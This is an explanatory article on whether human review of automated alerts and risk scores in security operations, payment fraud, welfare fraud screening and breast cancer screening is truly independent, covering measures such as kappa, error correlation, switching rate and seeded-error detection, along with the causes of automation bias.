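# Is human review of automated alerts and risk scores independent?

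## What independent review of an alert or score means

In human review of automated alerts, a person confirms or rejects what software has flagged before an organisation acts on it. Security teams use it for possible network intrusions. Banks, shops and welfare agencies use it for suspected fraud, and hospitals use it for scans that may show disease. The software issues an alert, which is a message that a case may need action, or a risk score, which is a number or category ranking how likely the case is to be harmful, fraudulent or diseased. Alerts, risk scores and machine recommendations are together called "automated output". The reviewer is the person who must act on the output, and an override is a decision that departs from it.

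Organisations tend to present the reviewer as a safeguard. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which uses software to screen some benefit payments for fraud, calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard" in its public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). When a person confirms a case that software has flagged, the review is a second check if the person weighed the evidence and came to the same view. If they just saw the flag and clicked "confirm", the review is nominal, meaning that it exists in the procedure but has little or no effect on the outcome. Much real review lies somewhere between the two, depending largely on what the reviewer sees and when.

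A false positive is a harmless case that the software flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, fraudulent or diseased. When it is low, false positives can outnumber correct flags. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) counted about 6 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany's breast screening programme. A detector that wrongly flagged only 4% of healthy women would flag about 40 of them for every 6 women with cancer.

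### Three workflows

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Detection programs read raw records of activity and raise alerts. In the arrangement that the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes, other software then filters, ranks and groups those alerts. A tier-1 analyst, who does the first sorting, then opens the next item in the queue. The analyst therefore learns that software has flagged the activity before seeing the evidence, and sees the evidence only if they look for it in the central log system. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a tier-2 investigator. A closed alert may get no further review, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), so wrongly closing one can let an attack continue.

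*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that security teams face thousands of alerts per day, with one to five minutes for each. The usual result is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread or half-read because most earlier ones were false. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes it to the combination of volume, false alarms and time pressure. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that vendors now also advertise AI agents that carry out the whole investigation. An analyst working behind such an agent may open a finished case file containing only the evidence the agent collected.

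In payment fraud, software decides most cases before an analyst sees them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at one large online merchant. A model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the purchases in between, plus a few that the merchant's own rules flag. Their screen shows the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may do more research or contact the customer. About 15% of the purchases in the study were fraudulent.

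Roughly four in five purchases get no human review. A fraudulent purchase that scores 480 will reach an analyst only if one of the merchant's rules catches it. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can correct false positives but not false negatives.

At DWP, by contrast, the reviewer does not see the score. People who have newly claimed Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a model picks out high-risk requests. A DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines each request without knowing that a model referred it. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests as a control group, so that a referral is not in itself a sign of suspicion. How much protection this gives depends on the number of control cases, and DWP withholds the scale of use. According to a DWP letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the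 cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Outsiders cannot work out how often staff disagreed with the model without also knowing how many flagged requests they approved.

Mammograms are a more complicated case, because many screening programmes already have two radiologists read each one, with a panel or third reader to settle disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) points out that the second radiologist may know the first one's decision. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) distinguishes three roles that AI can have in this process.

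When the AI is a separate reader, it assesses the images and the radiologists do their own reading without seeing its result. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) used this arrangement in Scotland with 10,889 women. After the ordinary readers had finished, senior readers saw the AI's marks only in the 1,345 cases where the AI recommended recalling the woman for more tests and the ordinary readers had not.

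When AI sorts cases, it determines how much human attention each one gets. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes how this worked in the Swedish MASAI trial, where the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 7, without any AI marks on the images. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 8 or 9, and two read each one scoring 10, all with AI marks.

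An on-screen AI assistant shows its assessment while the radiologist is still forming their own. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested a version that displayed a score beneath the images and a coloured mark over each suspicious spot, so radiologists saw the AI's assessment when they first looked at the images.

### Five senses of independence

People who call a review "independent" may mean any of five things, and a review can have some of them without the others.

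**Order** concerns whether the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the output. The German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied shows some outputs before the radiologist's judgement and others after it. A "normal" tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the case. For highly suspicious images, the system shows nothing until the radiologist has judged the case unsuspicious, then displays an alert with the suspected location and a request to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. They had formed an opinion before each alert, although a radiologist who knows the system could infer something from a missing "normal" tag. With tagged cases, there is no such prior opinion. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified ones, but reading times alone can't show whether the images were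 easier or the tag hurried the radiologists.

**Information** concerns whether the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked. Senior readers in the Scottish study recalled only 55 of the 1,345 women whom the AI alone had flagged, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. More than half of the dismissals rested on earlier mammograms that showed no notable change, which the AI did not use. This was a real second check, even though 63% of these reviews took 30 seconds or less, so speed alone is poor evidence of rubber-stamping. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, neither the radiologists nor the AI had earlier images. A reviewer in that position can still interpret the image differently, but has less evidence for detecting the software's errors.

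An output has **influence** if a different output on the same case would have changed the reviewer's decision. Nobody can observe this directly in a single case, since the reviewer sees only one output, but experiments can test for it by varying what reviewers see. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) found that fraud analysts decided faster but less accurately with the model's score on screen than with the transaction data alone, so the score had some effect. Alerts are meant to have some influence, since they would be useless if they never changed a decision. Influence becomes a problem when the output changes the decision and the evidence does not support the change.

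The mix of cases can also influence reviewers, even when they see no other opinion. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists a list in which half the women had cancer, without telling them the proportion. Working without AI, they flagged 59% of the cases, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34% of the same cases. An AI tool that sorts high-risk cases into one pile could influence the people who read that pile in much the same way, even if it never shows them a score.

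**Error correlation** is the degree to which the reviewer and the software fail on the same cases. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest customers, and a reviewer working alone would also wrongly suspect 100 of the 1,000. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, about 10 customers fall into both and lose their purchase, compared with all 100 if the sets are identical.

Two checkers can make the same mistakes without conferring. Some things, such as a faint tumour, are hard for anyone to see, and software may also have learned its mistakes from people. Alert-sorting programs often train on analysts' past decisions, and *CORTEX* cites one that imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. If analysts have habitually closed alerts from some real type of attack, the program will learn to close them too, and an analyst who checks its work is likely to agree. DWP's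 model trains on the outcomes of past advance requests, so it can learn any mistakes staff made in deciding them. Hiding the score from the reviewer does not prevent these shared mistakes. In the Scottish study, at least two human readers had missed each of the 11 extra cancers, so the software's mistakes differed from theirs to some extent.

**Authority** means having the time, the power and the safety to disagree. A few minutes per alert is not much time. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the merchant measures its analysts partly on speed, and that escalation is slow and expensive, though much more likely to reach the right answer. A default can limit a reviewer's power. In MASAI, according to Sossavi and colleagues, the rule was to recall women in the top 1% of AI risk unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive. A radiologist with mild doubts about the AI's reading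 could not act on them. Safety is harder to see from outside, but an analyst who is blamed for every approved fraud and never for refusing honest customers has a good reason to go along with a high score.

### One fraud alert

An invented case shows how these can differ. A customer who has just moved house orders an expensive laptop from a merchant like the one above. The model scores the order at 600, close to automatic refusal, because the delivery address is new and the amount is unusual for the account. The analyst ignores the score at first and reads the details, but finds them suspicious for the same two reasons and wrongly rejects the order.

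The review was independent in order, because the analyst decided before looking at the score, and in influence, because a score of 510 would have led to the same rejection. It was not independent in information, because the analyst had no information that the model lacked, or in errors, because both went wrong in the same way. The merchant therefore paid for a second check that added little to the first.

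Suppose instead that the analyst looks at the score straight away and leans towards rejecting, but escalates. A senior colleague rings the number that has been on the account for years, and the customer explains the move. This review fails on order because the analyst saw the score first. But it is the better check, because the call adds evidence the model lacked and settles the matter whatever the score was. It also depends on authority, since nobody would make the call if the merchant discouraged escalation.

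### Independence and accuracy

A review can be accurate without being independent. Suppose software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a reviewer working alone is wrong in 15. If the reviewer always follows the software, their errors fall to 5, but they add nothing as a check because the organisation would get the same results without them.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an automated output even when following it would improve decisions. A reviewer who does this may work hard, form a view of every case, and still make the results worse.

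The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Deferring to software is therefore a bias only when there is contradictory information to discount. The report adds that this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring work to overlook problems a system failed to flag, as well as to act on its wrong advice. Someone who trusts a "normal" tag over a visible lump shows automation bias just as much as someone who trusts a false alarm.

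A reviewer can be free of the software's influence and still not be judging cases. An analyst who closes every alert passes the test of influence, since no output could change the decision, and has the highest possible override rate. Similarly, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time but would never find a cancer. The decision also has to respond to the evidence, so that a different case would get a different answer. In the full sense, a review is independent when its result rests on the reviewer's own assessment of that evidence.

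Correct judgments do not show that a review was independent. The field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) gave 12 staff at one security operations centre real alarms from that centre. They judged 83% correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. They may have used skill they could not put into words, or they may have relied on knowing which alarms usually turn out to be harmless.

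An organisation can also use independent review to find where its software goes wrong. Based on staff decisions, DWP rates its model as about three times better than random selection at finding fraud. The comparison would be much less useful if staff had known which requests the model had picked. DWP's *UC Advances Model Fairness Assessment* (2025) used the same method and found that the model referred people in some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, yet staff confirmed fraud in a smaller share of those referrals. DWP decided to retrain the model.

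## How independence can be measured

Organisations that publish a figure about their human reviewers usually publish the agreement rate, which is the share of cases where the reviewer's decision matches the automated output. This rate is weak evidence of whether the review is independent. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and is right on 95% of them, and the reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. A perfect reviewer would produce that rate by overriding only the 500 wrong outputs, but so would a reviewer who overrode 500 cases at random and approved the rest unread. The random overrides would correct about 25 errors and introduce about 475 new ones, leaving about 950 wrong decisions, compared with 500 from the software alone.

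### Agreement by chance

Two accurate judges will often agree even if they judge independently. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) gives the example of two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time. They will both be right or both be wrong on at least 90% of cases, even if they never err on the same case.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, show how to correct for this. Suppose the software is right with probability p1, the reviewer is right with probability p2, and their errors are unrelated. The share of cases on which they are right together or wrong together is then:

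expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

For software that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, this comes to 86%. An agreement rate of 86% would therefore be no sign that this reviewer defers to the software. Geirhos and colleagues then measure how far the observed agreement exceeds the expected one, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

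A κ (kappa) of 0 means that the software and the reviewer succeed or fail together no more often than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that they always do. To calculate it, an organisation needs the right answer for every case, and both must have judged the same cases.

Two judges who are both wrong can still disagree if there are more than two possible answers. If a scan shows cancer, but the software labels it pneumonia and the radiologist labels it tuberculosis, their disagreement at least gives someone a reason to look again. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore separately measures how often two judges who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

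Reviewers can also agree with an AI at similar rates even when its advice influenced them by very different amounts. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) found that, after seeing an AI's advice, orthopaedists reading X-rays agreed with it 72% of the time and radiologists reading MRI scans agreed 71% of the time. Both groups had recorded a judgement before seeing the advice. The advice raised agreement, corrected for chance, by 0.27 on the X-rays and not at all on the MRI scans.

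A high agreement rate is still a reasonable cue to look closer. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wants organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone is not enough, because reviewers should agree with very good software most of the time.

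### When both checks fail

What an organisation most needs to know is how often an error gets past both the software and the reviewer. Call the software's error rate e1 and the reviewer's error rate e2. Then:

P(both wrong) = e1·e2 + φ·√(e1(1 − e1)·e2(1 − e2))

The product e1·e2 is the rate at which both judges would fail if their mistakes were unrelated. The rest of the formula adjusts for the error correlation, φ (phi). φ is zero when the mistakes are unrelated, positive when they fall on the same cases more often than chance would explain, and negative when each judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same sum for a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, with a single covariance term in place of φ and the square root.

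In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases with two possible answers, the software is wrong on 5% and the reviewer on 10%. If φ, the correlation between their errors, is 0, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, or 50, and the reviewer catches the other 450 of the software's 500 errors. If φ is 0.3, both are wrong on 0.005 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 2.46% of cases, or about 246, and the reviewer catches only about 254 of the software's errors.

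| In 10,000 cases | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 50 | 246 |
| Software errors the reviewer catches | 450 | 254 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides | 950 | 754 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 90% |

The reviewer is right 90% of the time in both columns, and the agreement rate differs by only four points. A manager watching those two figures would hardly notice that the reviewer now misses nearly half of the errors they used to catch.

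The reviewer also overrides some correct outputs. If the reviewer has the last word, the organisation makes 1,000 wrong decisions in either column, twice as many as the software would make alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software is useful mainly when a disagreement triggers a closer look, or when missing an error does far more harm than a mistaken override. With φ at 0, the two would disagree on 1,400 cases, and a perfect third check on those would leave 50 errors. With φ at 0.3, they would disagree on about 1,008 cases, but 246 errors would remain after the same check.

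A φ of 0.3 is also higher than it looks, because φ cannot exceed about 0.69 at these error rates. The software makes only 500 errors, so it and the reviewer cannot both be wrong in more than 500 cases.

Image recognition research gives some idea of what correlation is realistic. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the errors of people and vision models that had classified the same images separately, and found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. In the example above, a φ of 0.3 corresponds to a κ of 0.28. Classifying images is very different from investigating fraud, so this shows only that a correlation of that size can arise without any contact between person and machine. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of people and the image classifiers of 2020 on line drawings, or on pictures where the texture of one object covered the shape of another. The classifiers shared more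 errors with one another than people shared with one another, which is a reason to be cautious about using one program to check another.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face a similar problem when one operator action follows another. Since 1983 many of them have used five fixed levels of dependence, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite as one equation:

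P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)·k

Here k is the second action's error rate when it doesn't depend on the first, and a is the degree of dependence. The five levels set a at 0, 5%, about 14%, 50% and 100%. If the software makes 500 errors and the reviewer's k is 10%, these levels imply that the reviewer would miss about 50, 73, 114, 275 and 500 of them.

The choice of level therefore matters a great deal, but Yang and Park point out that the values never had a documented basis. They estimated *a* from student operators on a reactor simulator, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two joint failures. An organisation that knows of just a few errors missed by both its software and its staff would get an equally rough estimate.

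### Shared errors without influence

A high error correlation does not prove that the software swayed the reviewer, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are hard. The software is wrong on 400 of these and on 100 of the 9,500 easy ones. A reviewer who never sees the software's output is wrong on 300 of the hard cases and 700 of the easy ones. If their mistakes are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong on about 240 hard cases and 7 easy ones. The total of 247 is almost exactly what a φ of 0.3 produces, even though the software did not influence the reviewer.

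Strigini and colleagues describe the same problem with subtracting the reviewer's error rate when the software succeeds from the rate when it fails. In their example, the reviewer fails on 60% of hard cases and about 7% of easy ones, whether the software is right or wrong. Combining the two groups gives error rates of 49% when the software fails and 8% when it succeeds. The difference comes entirely from mixing the groups, but it could be mistaken for evidence that wrong outputs mislead the reviewer. Real cases aren't labelled by difficulty, and Strigini and colleagues warn that separating them properly may be infeasible.

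Detecting influence requires varying the output while holding the case fixed. One way is to have people judge the same cases with and without the software. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both ways. But readers may remember a case the second time, and few workplaces can review every case twice. The alternative is to randomise which output a reviewer sees on each case. With enough cases, those shown with each output will be about equally hard, so any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from the output.

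### Five measures

Each of these measures tells an organisation something that the agreement rate does not.

| Measure | Data needed | Sense of independence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, split by whether the output was right | Output, decision and true answer for each case | Error correlation |
| Switching rate | The reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the output | Influence |
| Weight of advice | Numerical estimates before and after seeing the output | Influence, by degree |
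| Algorithmic sensitivity | Decisions on cases where chance determined which of two scores the reviewer saw | Influence |
| Detection rate on seeded errors | Decisions on planted cases with a known wrong output | Error correlation; also influence, if other reviewers judge the same cases without the wrong output |

#### Split override rate

Suppose software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 alerts, and an analyst overrides 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. The analyst's override rate is 80% on wrong outputs and about 1% on right ones. The careless reviewer at the start of this section would score 5% on both, because random overrides don't depend on whether the output is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, the psychologists' term for picking out a faint signal from noise. In those terms, the analyst's hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is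 about 1%. Both rates are needed, because someone who overrides everything also catches every error. Researchers often measure only one of the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured how often people followed wrong advice but only 8 measured how often they rejected good advice.

The true answer is hard to know. A shop that refuses a purchase may never learn whether the customer was honest, and a security team that closes an alert may never learn whether the threat was real. If the organisation treats the reviewer's decision as the truth, every override counts as correct. Even with reliable answers, the split rate does not show whether a reviewer who accepted a correct output checked it or simply trusted it.

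#### Switching rate

The reviewer records a judgement, sees the software's output, and then makes a final decision. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the software's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this measure comes from research on how people use advice from other people. If an analyst disagrees with the software on 20 of 100 alerts and then switches on 12 of those 20, the rate is 60%. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists who saw an alert after judging a case unsuspicious switched 48% of the time.

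Switching to the software's answer can be an improvement, so researchers also split this rate by whether the software was right. Suppose the software was right in 12 of the analyst's 20 disagreements, and the analyst switched in 9 of those 12 and in 3 of the 8 where the software was wrong. The analyst then accepted good advice 75% of the time (9 of 12) and resisted bad advice 63% of the time (5 of 8). Raees and Papangelis call these figures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

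Switching rates can mislead in several ways. People sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them to look again, so a fair test needs a comparison group that reconsiders without seeing any output. A reviewer may also switch while still privately disagreeing, because overriding the software would mean trouble with a manager. That reviewer lacks the authority to override, but in the data this looks the same as being persuaded. The test also makes reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the output, while an analyst working through a queue of flagged alerts sees the flag first and may behave quite differently. Most of the evidence also comes from laypeople, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

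#### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, a researcher can measure how far it moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a fraud analyst puts the chance of fraud at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. The analyst has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 usually means the analyst adopted it.

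For yes-or-no decisions, this measure adds nothing to the switching rate because an analyst cannot move partway to the advice. It is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Because the formula ignores direction, an analyst who moved from 20% down to 10%, away from the advice, would also get 0.25. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 may describe a team whose analysts always move halfway to the advice, or one in which half ignore it and half copy it. Finally, a change in an estimate may not change the decision. If the shop refuses purchases only when the analyst's estimate is above 50%, moving from 20% to 30% makes no difference to the customer.

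#### Algorithmic sensitivity

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, define algorithmic sensitivity as the average change in decisions when reviewers see a more favourable score instead of a less favourable one for the same person:

algorithmic sensitivity = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

Y is 1 if the decision goes in the person's favour and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over everyone concerned. If 40% of people get a favourable decision when reviewers see the higher score and 30% when they see the lower one, the sensitivity is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A negative value would mean that reviewers make fewer favourable decisions when they see the higher score.

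The measure does not require knowing which decisions were correct, so it works even where no correct answer exists, as in the university admissions experiment for which Lee and colleagues devised it. Showing reviewers a deliberately worse score would be unfair to the people concerned, so Lee and colleagues used two models of similar accuracy that often scored the same applicant differently, and chose at random which score to display. Only cases that the two models score differently provide information.

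A result near zero is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues note that reviewers may be ignoring the score, or may be relying on it heavily while discounting small differences. Opposite reactions can also cancel out if some reviewers follow the score and others go against it. A fixed cut-off can hide complete deference. If an analyst rejects every purchase scoring above 550 without reading it, and the two models score a purchase at 560 and 610, the analyst will reject it either way. Small effects also take many cases to detect. Reliably distinguishing 40% from 30% takes roughly 350 cases in each group, but distinguishing 31% from 30% takes more than 30,000.

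A high value can also be misleading. Reviewers who rely on a score because it is usually right will be sensitive to it, and that reliance may improve their decisions.

#### Detection rate on seeded errors

If a bank plants 40 wrong outputs in its fraud queue and the analysts catch 30, their detection rate is 75%. The bank knows the true answers because it chose the cases, which avoids the main weakness of the split override rate. ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI systems, suggests something similar called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees. But 40 cases give only a rough estimate, since 30 catches are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%.

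A missed error may have been too hard for anyone to spot. To find out whether the wrong output caused the miss, the bank would have to give the same cases to other analysts without showing them the output. If they catch 38 of the 40, the output is probably making analysts miss errors, but if they also catch 30, the cases are difficult. The bank should also count how often analysts reject correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will find every planted error.

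The choice of cases can distort the result further. Obvious errors will make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers who know or guess that they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The mix of cases also affects the score, even when it does not change how people read. In a hypothetical example by Strigini and colleagues, readers miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where 20% are difficult to detect, but 18.9% in practice, where 10% are.

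#### Information and authority

None of the five measures directly tests whether reviewers have evidence that the software lacked, or whether they are free to disagree with it. To check for extra evidence, an organisation can look at the reasons reviewers give for overrides. The ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. Reasons that cite phone calls to customers or comparisons with earlier scans are better evidence of a second check than reasons that repeat the fields the model used. Reviewers can write these reasons after the event, so the organisation should compare them with records of what the reviewers opened. To check whether reviewers are free to disagree, it could collect their private judgements, promising not to use them against anyone, and compare them with the official decisions. If reviewers often disagree with the software in private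 but approve its output officially, their judgement is independent but the procedure prevents it from affecting decisions.

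## Why reviewers come to rely on automated outputs

Some reliance on software makes sense, because an alert or a score is evidence. Judging whether a reviewer relies on it too much requires knowing how much reliance it justifies.

### Rational deference and double counting

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent is 90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%. An analyst who defers rationally starts from that figure and doesn't treat the flag as a verdict, since about 85% of the flagged payments are honest.

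The analyst then finds that the customer's phone number is dead, which is five times as likely for a fraudulent payment as for an honest one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by five:

odds of fraud = (90 / 495) × 5 ≈ 0.91, which is a probability of 47.6%

This is right only if the software had not already used the phone number. If the software flags only payments with dead numbers, all 585 flagged payments have one, so a dead number doesn't help distinguish the 90 frauds from the 495 honest payments. The chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent is still 15.4%, and an analyst who counts the dead number again will be three times as confident as they should be.

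The overlap may also be partial. If dead numbers are still twice as common among the flagged frauds as among the other flagged payments, the answer is 26.7%. An analyst who doesn't know what went into the score cannot tell which of these figures is right. Reading the case more carefully may make the analyst's estimate worse, because it will turn up more of the features that the software has already counted.

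Similar arithmetic applies when the software does not flag a payment. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged payments are fraudulent, or about 0.1%. A dead phone number that the software had not used would raise the probability of fraud to about 0.5%, so approving the payment is still sensible. When one of these payments turns out to be fraudulent, the approval will look just like automation bias in the record, because the analyst trusted the software despite evidence against it.

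### Shifting the threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes a yes-or-no judgement by the judge's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones (d′) and the threshold, which is how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to flight decks, power plants and automated factories, where an automatic monitor alerts a human monitor.

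An alert should lower the reviewer's threshold and silence should raise it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the ideal threshold as:

β = U × (1 − p)/p × P(output | harmless)/P(output | harmful)

Here β is how many times more likely the reviewer's own evidence must be in a harmful case than in a harmless one before they should say yes. The base rate is p, and U is how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. In the payments example, if the two mistakes are equally bad, an analyst without software should reject a payment only on evidence at least 99 times more likely in a fraud than in a legitimate payment. If the software flags the payment, that threshold falls to 5.5, and if it doesn't, the threshold rises to about 940.

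Meyer and Kuchar also give an example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, half the cases are harmful, and the reviewer and the alerting system are equally good judges. On their figures, a reviewer who shifts the threshold by the ideal amount would miss 43% of the harmful cases for which the system gives no alert, compared with 12% of those cases when working alone. But the reviewer's overall miss rate would stay at about 12%, while false alarms would fall from 58% of harmless cases to 45%. A reviewer can therefore have a much higher miss rate when the system gives no alert, even when shifting the threshold ideally.

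The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the system use unrelated evidence. That assumption fails when a fraud analyst reads the same fields the model uses. If the analyst shifts their threshold by the full amount and then gives those fields their full weight, they count the same evidence twice.

In the experiments on aided detection that Meyer and Kuchar describe, people mostly moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. The main exception was a study in which participants listened for a sound while a light signalled when it was likely. When the light was highly reliable, they seemed to listen less and follow the light more, although their hearing alone would still have been more accurate than the light. A shift in threshold does not fully explain this, because listening less also meant collecting less evidence.

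### Attention and silence

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute over-reliance to where people direct their attention. They find that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task. An analyst who has searched hundreds of unflagged cases and found nothing has little reason to search the next one, particularly with a queue waiting. The analyst can then miss the rare case that the software should have flagged.

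On this account, a system's failure to flag a problem should mislead reviewers more than a false alert does. A false alert directs them to a particular payment or spot on a scan, where they may notice that nothing is wrong. When the system flags nothing, they have no particular place to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

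Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is not acting because there is no alert. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Security analysts see false alarms every day but may never learn of an attack that the software missed. They could therefore become quick to dismiss alerts while still assuming that no alert means no attack.

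*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the automated advice, but we can't tell from compliance alone whether the pilots failed to read them or read them and still believed the checklist.

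Jovchevski and colleagues call the first of these, failing to look at the evidence, weak automation bias, and the second, trusting the machine over what one has seen, strong automation bias. They cite work by Skitka and colleagues suggesting that which bias is more common depends on how hard the evidence is to get. When all the information was easy to get, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted who would follow bad advice. When people had to work for the information, effort and vigilance mattered more. If that holds in practice, weak bias should be the main problem for security analysts who have to search a central log, and strong bias for fraud analysts who already have everything on screen.

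Later research has also weakened the link between automation bias and multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces.

Reviewers may also rely on a tool they don't trust. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. They found that it increased some readers' errors on some cases, even though users said they mistrusted it. The researchers suggest that readers may run out of time explaining away false marks, dismiss a correct mark because it sits among many absurd ones, or rely on a tool they think little of when they are unsure and have no better source.

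That last route would make reliance greatest on hard cases. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* similarly found that people in a shape-sorting task sought the software's help more often, and were influenced by it more, on difficult items. If the software also makes most of its mistakes on hard cases, reviewers will be most influenced by it where it is least reliable, and their errors will become more correlated with the software's.

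### Rare targets

Even without software, people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues that established this. Participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. The standard explanation, from Wolfe and Van Wert, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before deciding that something is a target.

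When nearly all alerts in a queue are false, real attacks are the rare target, and the theory predicts that analysts will close alerts too readily. It also predicts that reviewers will confirm outputs too readily when the software is right 95% of the time, because its errors are then the rare target. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, found that people needed less information to declare a match as mismatched faces became rarer, which fits the second prediction.

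Software may make the problem worse. In earlier experiments that Kunar describes, laypeople trained to find rare cancers on mammograms found more when a computer mark was in the right place, but missed many more when the mark was in the wrong place or absent.

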